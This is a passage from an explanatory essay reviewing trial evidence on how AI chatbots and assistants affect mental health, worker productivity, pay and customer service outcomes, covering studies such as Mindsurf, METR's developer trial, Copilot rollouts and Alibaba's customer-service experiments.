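The results are quite different for apps designed to relieve distress. In *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026) tested Mindsurf, a commercial app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary, guided exercises and self-assessments. The app draws on cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and take up activities that improve their mood. The 1,964 participants were Mexican women with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, recruited through social media. Half got the app at once, and the other half after six months.

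Over those six months, access improved mental health by 0.29 SD. Among women with access, 50 percent had at least moderate depression, compared with 62 percent of those without. Access also made severe depression less common, so there doesn't seem to be a group that got much worse despite the average gain. Women with access also slept about ten minutes longer, missed less work and felt less isolated. Because 87 percent of those offered the app downloaded it, the effect of using it is only slightly larger than the effect of access, at about 0.29 ÷ 0.87 = 0.33 SD.

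The women kept these gains even though most stopped using the app. The share using it fell from 82 percent in the first week to about 10 percent after six months. Total use averaged 242 minutes, equal to about 16 days of using ChatGPT for 15 minutes a day. Angelucci and colleagues think participants learned useful habits early on, such as sleep routines and breathing exercises, and no longer needed the app.

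They could test this because the trial also took access away. After three months, the researchers randomly assigned the women with access to keep either the full app or only the mood diary. Those who kept the full app used it 39 percent more than the others, but their mental health was not detectably better. Getting the app in the first place had helped the women considerably, so a researcher who had run only the second experiment might have concluded that the app was useless.

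Like Zhao and colleagues' participants, these women knew which group they were in. Angelucci and colleagues therefore told a random subset of participants what the study was expected to find. If people had been adjusting their answers to please the researchers, telling them this should have made the effect look larger, but it didn't.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues tested another app, Kai, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*. They randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with Kai, to in-person group therapy or to a waiting list. At the end, students with Kai scored 2.15 points lower than those on the waiting list on a 21-point anxiety scale, about 2 points lower on a depression scale and about 9 points higher on a 100-point well-being scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ. The improvements in anxiety and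 well-being were still present three months later, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*, but by then about 35 percent of each group had dropped out.

Students with Kai were 2.17 points less anxious than those in group therapy, and less anxious than those on the waiting list by almost the same margin. Group therapy in this trial was therefore no better for anxiety than waiting. Headlines stressed that Kai had beaten human therapy, but the trial provides little evidence of how Kai would compare with therapy that works.

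Other trials found less benefit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a six-week trial of Flourish, an app that suggests activities such as complimenting someone. About half of the 486 American students in the trial were given the app. Their positive feelings, loneliness and belonging improved slightly compared with a waiting list, but their depression, anxiety and stress did not. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app, and a third owns shares in it. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports on a trial of the app Wysa among patients in London who were waiting for National Health Service therapy. Only 76 patients took part, and 30 of them dropped out. Depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it, so comparing only Wysa users' scores before and after would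 have made the app seem responsible for a change that also happened without it.

### What a waiting list measures

A waiting-list control group receives the treatment once the trial is over. The delayed access makes it easier to recruit people who want help and to justify withholding it for a while. The design also includes a group without the assistant, which most trials of general chatbots lack.

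But people on a waiting list may not behave as they normally would. Someone who expects an app in three months may put off looking for a therapist. In the Mexican trial, women with access to Mindsurf were 35 percent more likely to have seen a therapist in the past month. Angelucci and colleagues attribute this to the app, which may have made therapy seem more manageable. The same gap would appear if some women in the other group were putting off therapy while they waited for the app.

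People on a waiting list also miss the attention and hope that come with starting something new. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit of Flourish may come from that attention and hope rather than from what the app does. Researchers can give the comparison group another activity instead of a waiting list, as Li did with the journal. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the comparison group played word games while the others chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot.

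*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of trials with university students, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Mental health chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 SD and anxiety by 0.44 SD compared with waiting lists and similarly weak alternatives, but they had no reliable advantage over another chatbot. The second result comes from only two small trials, which compared a chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that mostly turns users' statements into questions. The estimates are so imprecise that MYLO could have been much better or much worse than ELIZA.

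A waiting list is the relevant comparison for a person who has no other help, and hope and attention are real benefits. The comparison is misleading only if someone concludes that the app's particular methods produced the gain, or that a person with other sources of help would gain as much.

| Trial | What it tested | Compared with | Length | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 625 people | 14 days without AI | One day without AI | 2 weeks, then 2 more | Less loneliness without AI; no significant change in mood |
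| Luettgau and colleagues, 2,302 | Advice from a chatbot | Chatting about hobbies with a chatbot | One conversation, then 2–3 weeks | No lasting difference in well-being |
| Fang and colleagues, 981 | ChatGPT by voice, or on set topics | ChatGPT by text, or on any topic | 4 weeks | Small differences; no group without a chatbot |
| Kirk and colleagues, 2,028 | Warm chatbots | Cold chatbots | 4 weeks | No difference in emotional or social health |
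| Li, 296 | Supportive chatbot | Journal, or texting a student | 2 weeks | Chatbot no better than journal; student better |
| Angelucci and colleagues, 1,964 | Mindsurf | Access six months later | 6 months | Mental health 0.29 SD better |
| Shoshani and colleagues, 995 | Kai | Waiting list, or group therapy | 12 weeks | Less anxiety than either |
| Cachia and colleagues, 486 | Flourish | Waiting list | 6 weeks | Slightly better well-being; no change in depression |

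### Why the gains don't carry over to general assistants

The Mexican trial doesn't establish that AI chatbots in general, including ChatGPT, are good for mental health, because the apps differ from general assistants. Mindsurf's chatbot discusses only mental health and directs people to exercises. Professionals review a sample of its conversations, and software checks for signs of acute distress. Kai was "more than a chatbot," its lead researcher told PsyPost in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, because conversation is only one layer of it. A human support team is also available day and night, according to EurekAlert!, a research news service. A trial that tests all these features together can't isolate the AI's effect.

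The participants differ as well. The women in Mexico and the students in Israel were in distress, so they had room to improve, and the women had shown they wanted to by responding to advertisements about emotional well-being. Flourish had no significant effect on depression among ordinary students. People who use ChatGPT to plan a trip are more like the students in the Flourish trial.

The apps also lead people to do more in the rest of their lives. Women with Mindsurf exercised more, went out more often and felt less isolated after using it for about four hours in total. A general assistant that someone consults every day for years has far more opportunity to replace other people. That is why using an AI app can reduce loneliness in one trial while giving up AI reduces it in another.

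The best evidence that the gains might carry over to general assistants comes from a small trial. Kuta (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires only. After three weeks, the therapy chatbot had reduced depression on one standard scale by 0.47 SD and ChatGPT by 0.44 SD, compared with questionnaires only. If a general assistant works as well as one built for therapy, the special design may matter little.

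The trial found no clear difference between the therapy chatbot and ChatGPT, but it was too small to show that they are equally good. With 44 people assigned to the therapy chatbot and 60 to ChatGPT, it could easily have missed a modest difference. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. The ChatGPT group also didn't use ChatGPT in the ordinary way, because they were told to talk to it as if it were an AI therapist, three times a week for at least ten minutes. At most, the trial suggests that ChatGPT may help some people when they use it like a therapy app.

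A trial comparing ordinary personal conversations with no assigned conversations would help fill the gap, and *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) registers one. Half of the participants will have daily personal conversations with a generative AI for 28 days while the others carry on as usual. The researchers will measure how lonely participants feel and how much time they spend with other people.

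## Trials of productivity at work

The ChatGPT users who went without AI for two weeks also lost its help with practical tasks. Researchers usually measure such help as productivity, meaning how long people take on a task, how many tasks they finish, or how highly graders rate the results. If each task takes 20 percent less time, a worker can finish 25 percent more tasks in the same hours (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25).

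Productivity trials usually test only whether people get more done, but workers also care about their pay, their free time and how stressful or interesting their days are. An office worker might answer a fifth more letters with an assistant for the same hours and pay. To conclude that he is better off, we would have to assume that he really gets more done, which is doubtful if a colleague has to correct his letters. We would also have to assume that some of the gain reaches him, as money, time or more pleasant work, and that it is worth more to him than anything he loses, such as the satisfaction of writing a good letter himself.

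### Writing and programming

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave writing tasks to 444 college-educated professionals and let some of them use ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised the quality of the writing by 0.45 standard deviations and cut the time it took by 0.83 standard deviations, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026). If scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average writer to about the 67th percentile for quality and make them faster than about 80 percent of people without ChatGPT. The people who had done worst without ChatGPT gained the most.

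*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) points out that participants in such experiments get a single task that suits the tool, whereas people at work have to discover for themselves where it helps. This difference tilts the experiments in AI's favor.

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three workplace experiments covering 4,867 software developers in total. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer each gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as people typed. The main outcome was how many pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review) each developer completed per week.

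| Company | Increase in pull requests among users | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 13 points |
| Accenture | 18% | 19 points |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% | 43 points |
| Combined | 26% | 10 points |

The 95 percent confidence interval for the combined effect, about two standard errors on each side of the estimate, runs from 6 to 46 percent. Cui and colleagues weighted each company's estimate by one over its squared standard error, so less precise estimates have less influence. Microsoft's estimate received 64 percent of the weight and the manufacturer's received 6 percent. Of the three estimates, only Microsoft's is statistically significant by itself.

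These estimates are for developers who used Copilot. The effect of being offered it was much smaller, because many developers never tried it. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5 percent. Accenture also began another experiment but abandoned it after laying off 42 percent of the participants. The estimate from that experiment was negative and very imprecise, and including it would lower the combined effect to 21 percent.

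More pull requests may not mean more work done. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that developers can split the same work into smaller pieces, or write longer code that does nothing extra. Cui and colleagues reply that the size of a pull request tends to be stable within a company. Their results on quality were mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers approved code from Copilot users about 10 percent more often, but at Accenture the success rate of attempts to compile code fell by 17 percent. The published version of their paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, acknowledges that results vary across the experiments. None of the outcomes concerned developers' hours, pay or feelings.

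### Less time on email

Dillon and colleagues' trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, Word and video meetings, comes closer to what workers care about. Between September 2023 and October 2024, 66 large firms gave Copilot to a randomly chosen half of 7,137 workers for six months, while Microsoft's software recorded how long all of them spent in each application.

Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut this by 1.3 hours. Dillon and colleagues estimate that regular users, who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks, saved 3.6 hours. As in the sleep example, they divided the effect of access by take-up, measured here as the difference in the share of regular users between the two groups, about 36 percentage points. This assumes that Copilot saved no time for people who used it less often. If it did, 3.6 hours is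 too high. A later version of the paper, from November 2025, reports a saving of two hours a week among users.

Access also reduced email outside working hours by 18 minutes a week, from 2.2 hours, and gave people an extra 1.4 hours in blocks of at least half an hour without email. Time in meetings didn't change, and people did not complete significantly more documents. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers changed the habits they could change alone, such as how they sorted their inbox. Shortening a meeting requires everybody's agreement, and the typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot.

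The records don't cover what people did with the time they saved, or whether they felt less rushed. The email figures may also be slightly off, because they count time from when someone opened an email and so may miss time spent asking Copilot's separate chat window what was in the inbox.

Trials can also measure relationships at work. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Lakhani, 2026), a field experiment on teamwork at Procter & Gamble, examined AI's effect on social engagement as well as performance. But most trials measure only output. About half of American workers reported using AI in January 2026. According to *Humans in the Loop* (2026), a study of more than twenty companies, AI's effect on the quality of their jobs was still largely unclear.

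### The developers who thought they were faster

Becker and colleagues, of the research nonprofit METR, randomly assigned access to AI by task rather than by person. They recruited 16 experienced developers who had regularly worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real work that needed doing, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. When AI was not allowed, they could still use search engines, including those with some AI features.

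The 16 developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Every developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers could not distort the comparison, and even a sample this small could be informative.

The quantity of interest is the percentage change in time per task:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The raw averages give an increase of 34 percent. By bad luck, though, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the forecasts that developers had made before the coin toss. Suppose that tasks took 134 minutes with AI and 100 minutes without, but the forecasts imply that the first set would have taken 113 minutes even without AI. The increase due to AI is then 134 ÷ 113 − 1, or 19 percent. Becker and colleagues made this correction with a regression, which in simplified form is

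ln(time) = a + b × AI + c × ln(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. For two tasks with the same forecast, the percentage change due to AI is e^b − 1, which came to 19 percent.

The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24 percent. After the trial, they still believed it had shortened them by 20 percent, when it had actually lengthened them by 19 percent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off than the developers' had been. Economists predicted a 39 percent reduction and machine learning researchers predicted 38 percent.

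The developers were reasonably good at judging time in general. The 19 percent figure comes from times they reported themselves, and their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could tell a long task from a short one. But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they couldn't see how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings show that developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Nate Rush, who helped run the trial, says in Rogelberg's *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (2026) that even useful code often took a lot of cleaning up before it fit the project.

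Some developers found working with AI less effortful and may have mistaken ease for speed, though Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way. If the developers did make this mistake, they could have been less productive with AI and still better off on a hedonist account of well-being, because their work was more relaxed. The extra time would then mainly cost whoever was paying for it, in this case METR, which paid developers $150 an hour.

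These developers reported that AI saved them 20 percent of their time, but they actually took 19 percent longer with it. This gap between belief and measurement affects every survey that asks people how much time AI saves them, so their answers are weak evidence that it saves any. The size of the error will differ between jobs and tools, so the 39-point gap can't be used to correct other surveys.

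The slowdown occurred with tools from early 2025, among experts working on code they knew very well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better AI might speed up even these developers. METR's February 2026 follow-up found a much weaker effect among newly recruited developers, but METR considers this "very weak evidence" because of who took part, according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026). Even if better tools end the slowdown, developers could easily keep misjudging their effect, because they still wouldn't see how long the same work would have taken without AI.

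Working faster with AI can also create more work for colleagues. *Vibe Coding* cites records from 22,000 developers, collected by the company Faros AI up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more, but the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per pull request had grown several times faster. There was no comparison group, so AI may not be the only cause. A trial that counted only each developer's own output would miss these problems.

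### Does AI help people with less schooling catch up?

Trials inside a company compare people the company has already selected, often for similar qualifications. Cruces and colleagues wanted to know whether AI narrows the gap between people with more and less education, so they recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina in late 2025. The more educated group had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree.

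Each participant had to answer an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria. The answer had to explain the cause and propose a solution, using a report with text, a table and a figure. About half of the participants, chosen at random, could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The table shows each group's average score in standard deviations, with the average for people who had less schooling and no assistant set to zero.

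| | Without the assistant | With the assistant | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less schooling | 0 | 1.24 | 1.24 |
| More schooling | 0.55 | 1.38 | 0.83 |
| Gap | 0.55 | 0.14 | |

The assistant closed three quarters of the gap between people with more and less schooling, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant. People with less schooling who had the assistant did much better than people with more schooling who didn't. Access also saved 1 to 1.5 minutes on a task that took less than 11, and made people about 7 percentage points more likely to call the task easy.

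A language model graded the answers, and it might have favored text written by another language model. To check this, two economics students graded a tenth of the answers without knowing who had used the assistant, and their scores closely matched the model's. About 13 percent of the group without the assistant seem to have used AI anyway, which probably makes the estimated effects too small.

The higher scores reflect what people could do with the assistant. Of those who used it, 64 percent pasted its text into their answer in full. Immediately afterwards, everyone answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among people with less schooling, those who had used it scored slightly higher than those who had worked alone, by 0.17 SD, so they had learned something. But they were again 0.20 SD behind people with more schooling who had also had the assistant.

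People can become more productive without earning more, as the trial by Cruces and colleagues shows. The researchers ranked each participant against others with the same level of schooling and the same access to the assistant. The top third received gift cards worth about $18, the middle third received half as much, and the bottom third received nothing. The assistant raised scores by about one standard deviation, but average pay was the same with and without it because the rules fixed the average in advance. The same happens when an employer gives bonuses to the best third of the staff and everyone has an assistant.

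AI sometimes helps stronger performers more than weaker ones. Cruces and colleagues mention a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which experienced developers gained the most. They also mention a field experiment that gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business adviser. Access had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well gained, and those who were struggling lost. Because entrepreneurs keep their own profits, this experiment is unusually good evidence of whether users were better off, at least financially.

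### Who keeps the gain

Employees share any gain with their employer, and the split is hard to observe. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for the workers' share in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including teachers, accountants and software developers, about their use of chatbots. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

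Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9 percent more than similar workers who had neither. But they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect on pay = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

The researchers measured changes in pay and recorded hours from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Two years later, the effects on both were close to zero, and the confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day, or who said they saved more than an hour a day, had no detectable gains. When asked directly, 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had not affected their pay.

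This was not a randomized trial. The method assumes that without chatbots, the pay of users and non-users would have changed by the same amount. It would miss any effect that changed everyone's pay equally. Humlum and Vestergaard think such an effect is unlikely, partly because nearly all non-users also reported no change.

The result doesn't show that employers kept the whole gain, because the gain may have been small. An earlier version of the study (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) put the average self-reported time saving at 3 percent. If that saving was real and a third of it reached workers as a 1 percent raise, the study could not have distinguished the raise from zero. It can rule out a raise of the full 3 percent. The study also can't show whether employers' profits rose, because its data on company finances end in 2022.

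People put most of the time they saved back into their jobs. About this time, 85 percent of the chatbot users said they used it for other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent said they took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other work exists only because of AI. Even 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work, mostly dealing with their students' use of AI.

Workers may have gained in ways that pay records don't capture. Some reported enjoying their jobs more, and Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that people might accept unchanged pay if their work is easier or more engaging. Small reductions in email outside working hours, like those in the Copilot trial, would probably not appear in official records of hours either.

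People who changed occupation are a possible exception. Chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have done so, and the earnings of users who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard think chatbots may give newcomers access to expertise they lack. However, people often change jobs to earn more, with or without AI, so a better comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation.

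The workers most at risk from AI may be those who are never hired. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in 2025 that employment of early-career workers had fallen sharply in American occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no steeper at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Young workers' share of employment in the exposed occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points in two years, and they calculate that this encouragement can explain at most 0.14 points of the drop.

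Some firms may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to take over the work, whether or not they had adopted it themselves. Neither a comparison of adopters with other firms nor any of the workplace trials would detect this, since the trials include only people who already have a job.

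## Customer service: speed, ratings and solved problems

Productivity trials usually follow only the person who uses the assistant. In customer service, researchers can also check whether the customer fared better. An assistant may help a support agent (an employee who answers customers) reply faster, and the customer may get a better or worse answer as a result.

Customer service is also unusually easy to study. Companies log the time of every message and can see which customers wrote again the next day. A large company has thousands of agents doing similar work, so researchers can randomly choose which of them get an assistant. Software usually matches customers with agents, so customers can't seek out the agents who have one.

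### What companies count

Issues resolved per hour measures an agent's output. It is the product of two things:

issues resolved per hour = chats per hour × share of chats that resolve the issue

An agent who handles three chats an hour and resolves 80 percent of them resolves 2.4 chats an hour. If an assistant raises the agent's pace to four chats an hour but the resolution rate falls to 70 percent, the agent resolves 2.8. Productivity by this measure rises 17 percent, but the share of customers who leave with their problem unsolved grows from 20 to 30 percent.

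Companies also track customer ratings and repeat contact, which is the share of chats after which the same customer returns with the same problem within a few days. Repeat contact covers every chat, including those that nobody rates. But it is an imperfect sign of an unsolved problem, because some customers come back about a late parcel whatever the agent did, and others give up and don't return.

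### A staggered rollout at a software company

*Generative AI at Work*, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, was the first large study of a generative AI assistant in a real workplace, a Fortune 500 software company. It was published in 2025 and covers 5,172 support agents, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), but its data date from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The assistant was trained on millions of the company's past conversations. During chats, it suggested replies that agents could send, change or ignore.

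The company gave the assistant to about 1,300 agents in phases rather than by lottery, most of them between November 2020 and February 2021. Economists call this a staggered rollout, and it lets researchers compare agents who have the tool with agents who don't have it yet. In the following invented example, an early team gets the assistant in December and a late team gets it in February.

| Issues resolved per hour | November | January | March |
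|---|---|---|---|
| Early team | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Late team | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

Between November and January, the early team improved by 0.5 and the late team by 0.2. The late team had no assistant yet, so agents were improving by 0.2 anyway, through practice or easier customers. The remaining 0.3 of the early team's improvement is the effect of the assistant, a gain of about 14 percent over the 2.2 the team would have reached without it. Humlum and Vestergaard used the same method, difference-in-differences, for Danish pay.

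In the second half of the table, the early team is a poor comparison for the late team because it was still learning to use the assistant. Between January and March the late team improved by 0.5 and the early team by 0.4, but part of the early team's gain was also an effect of the assistant. Subtracting all of it gives an effect of only 0.1, which is too low. If agents without an assistant would have gained another 0.2, the true effect on the late team was again 0.3. Researchers avoid this error by comparing each team only with agents who have no access yet or never get it. The software company had thousands of agents who never got access.

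The method gives misleading results if managers start with their most promising teams, which would have improved faster anyway. In their study of another staggered introduction, Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas checked for this by testing whether agents' characteristics predicted when each agent got access (*Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*). Such a test can reveal favoritism based on traits in the company's records, but not favoritism based on a manager's hunch about who was about to improve.

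The assistant raised issues resolved per hour by 14 percent on average, two of the researchers report in *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024). The published article puts the gain at about 15 percent, according to *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). The least skilled and least experienced fifth of agents gained up to 35 percent, while the top fifth gained almost nothing. *Generative AI Can Boost Productivity Without Replacing Workers* (Savchuk, 2023) reports that agents with two months on the job and the assistant did as well as agents with six months and no assistant. The researchers attribute this to the assistant learning the best agents' habits from old conversations and passing them on to beginners.

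The evidence on customers is less clear. Savchuk's article on the first version of the study reports that customers were happier, judging by surveys and the language they used. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published version found little average change in satisfaction or in the share of issues resolved. When agents had the assistant, customers spoke to them more kindly and asked for a supervisor less often. But some of the best agents got slightly lower satisfaction scores with it.

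Agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit. On a desire theory this matters a good deal, because people tend to stay in jobs they prefer to their alternatives. Brynjolfsson guessed that agents enjoy the job more when customers like them, but said the researchers didn't know for sure. He concluded that employees, customers and stockholders "were better off." Lower turnover supports this for employees, but the published results support only the claim that customers were served faster and, on average, no worse.

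### Higher ratings, the same number of solved problems

Ni and colleagues studied an assistant that was assigned at random, unlike the one at the software company. Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, gave it to 2,895 support agents for four weeks in January and February 2024, while 3,045 others worked without it. All 5,940 had been in the job for less than a year. The agents without it kept their usual tools, such as a searchable library of standard replies, so for the agents, the experiment compares having the assistant with having none. The records cover 2.56 million chats and 0.39 million ratings, including the four weeks before the experiment.

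The assistant worked mainly at the start of a chat, when it suggested a diagnosis of the problem and a solution. Agents used its suggestions in only 22 percent of chats, and 18 percent of agents with access never used it.

| | Usual level | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 36 seconds | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | 466 seconds | −1.1% | −4.1% |
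| Customer rating (1 to 5) | 3.46 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | 35% | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 38% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

Access had small effects. It saved customers about five seconds of a chat that lasted almost eight minutes and raised ratings by about 0.02 standard deviations. With so many chats, though, neither effect is likely to be due to chance.

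The experiment assigned the assistant to agents at random, so it has a comparison group, which satisfaction ratings often lack. Only about 15 percent of chats got a rating, but the assistant hardly changed that share. The customers who rated their chats therefore seem to have been slightly more satisfied because of the assistant.

The repeat contacts make it unlikely that agents were solving more problems, though a manager who saw only the ratings would probably conclude that they were. The confidence interval for the effect of access runs from about 0.4 percentage points fewer repeat contacts to 0.4 points more, so any improvement was tiny. The interval for the effect of use is wider, at about 1.8 points in either direction.

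Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to Taobao's rules, which determine what an agent may offer. The assistant could help agents recognize a refund problem sooner, but it could not authorize a refund that the rules forbade. It did make the conversation easier for customers, who wrote shorter messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often only had to confirm what the agent had said. Agents who used the assistant also replied about 5 percent faster.

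Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes a similar limit in Zhang and Narayandas's study of 138 agents and more than 250,000 conversations. With AI suggestions, agents replied 22 percent faster and showed more empathy, but customers complaining again about the same problem, such as a recurring delivery failure, barely became more positive.

Ni and colleagues argue that a better experience has value even when it doesn't change the outcome, and that a company counting only solved problems would overlook it. A hedonist should agree, since dealing with a complaint is unpleasant and the assistant made it slightly less so. But customers gave their ratings at the end of the chat, before many of them could know whether their refund would arrive. The experiment shows a small gain in how customers felt about the chat and no gain in solving the problems most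 of them had come with.

### Worse service from the best agents

These figures are averages, and the effects differed greatly between agents. Ni and colleagues ranked agents by their ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. Access to the assistant raised the ratings of the lowest fifth by 0.81 points and lowered those of the top fifth by 0.28 points. The top fifth's rate of repeat contacts also rose by 0.9 percentage points.

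The top agents used the assistant least, in 18 percent of their chats compared with 39 percent for the lowest fifth of agents. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the way top agents worked. Agents usually have two or three chats open at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent about a quarter more time away from each chat, often to start on another customer's problem. Their customers waited longer for replies late in the chat, and more of them wrote again within ten minutes. The researchers present this as a plausible explanation, not proof, and the estimate for time away is only weakly significant.

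Luck may account for part of the pattern. Some agents rank in the top fifth because they happened to get pleasant customers for a month, and their ratings will tend to fall afterwards with or without an assistant. Likewise, some agents in the lowest fifth were unlucky and will recover. Comparing agents who have an assistant with equally ranked agents who don't should remove this drift, because it affects both groups. But the average rating of the lowest fifth with access rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81, which would mean that the lowest fifth without access did not recover at all. That is surprising if luck affected the ranking at all, so the true differences between strong and weak agents could be smaller than the estimates. However, Ni and colleagues report similar results when they rank agents by other measures, such as speed, and the software company's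 best agents also gained little or nothing.

### When AI answers the customer itself

In the Taobao experiment, customers always dealt with a person. A few months later Alibaba tested a system that wrote to customers and carried out the work itself while an employee supervised. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024, including two weeks before the system started.

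For the second half of the month, 302 randomly chosen workers had the system, and the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The AI took on only standard problems, which made up 5.8 percent of chats. The supervising worker could take over at any time, and an algorithm requested help when it detected a frustrated customer or a problem the AI couldn't handle. For customers with standard problems, this compares the AI with no assistant, which here means normal service from a human.

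These chats became about 15 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on the five-point scale. Repeat contact within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.6 points to an increase of about 5. However, an analysis by hour instead of by day found a significant increase, so it is unclear whether the AI solved fewer problems than people did.

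Customers whose problems the AI could not take on still chatted with human workers, who now had more attention to spare, and the ratings these customers gave rose slightly, by 0.09 points. Because they were 94 percent of all customers, the average rating across all chats did not fall. A company tracking only that average would have missed the lower satisfaction among customers served by the AI.

Wang and colleagues grouped the AI's chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats handled entirely by people. The table shows changes in chat length as percentages, converted from the logarithms they report.

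| What happened | Share of AI's chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Algorithm flagged a technical problem | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

When the algorithm flagged frustration, the worker who took over also wrote fewer messages than in the other cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard once they think they can't win a customer back. In Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, who worked on both Alibaba experiments, says having a human take over "may not be effective at all" with very negative customers.

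The figures for frustrated customers probably exaggerate the harm done by the AI, because frustration wasn't randomly assigned and some of those customers would have been annoyed with a person too. The researchers matched their chats with human chats about similar problems, but couldn't identify the human chats in which the customer would have lost patience with an AI. The result for chats that the AI finished alone is harder to explain this way, since those chats went smoothly enough that nobody stepped in. They took about half as long and led to no more repeat contacts, but customers still rated them 0.86 points lower.

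In the first Alibaba experiment, ratings rose although agents solved no more problems. Customers came back no more often after the chats that AI finished alone, but their ratings of those chats fell. Ratings in this setting seem to depend heavily on what the conversation is like, and a company can't infer from them how many problems it has solved.

The workers may have gained, because Alibaba paid them by the chat, including chats that the AI finished for them. But taking over after the AI fails may be tiring, and Lu worries about the morale of workers who would do nothing else. The system dates from 2024, and a better one could handle more kinds of problems and might irritate fewer people.

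### A retailer whose other customers got no service

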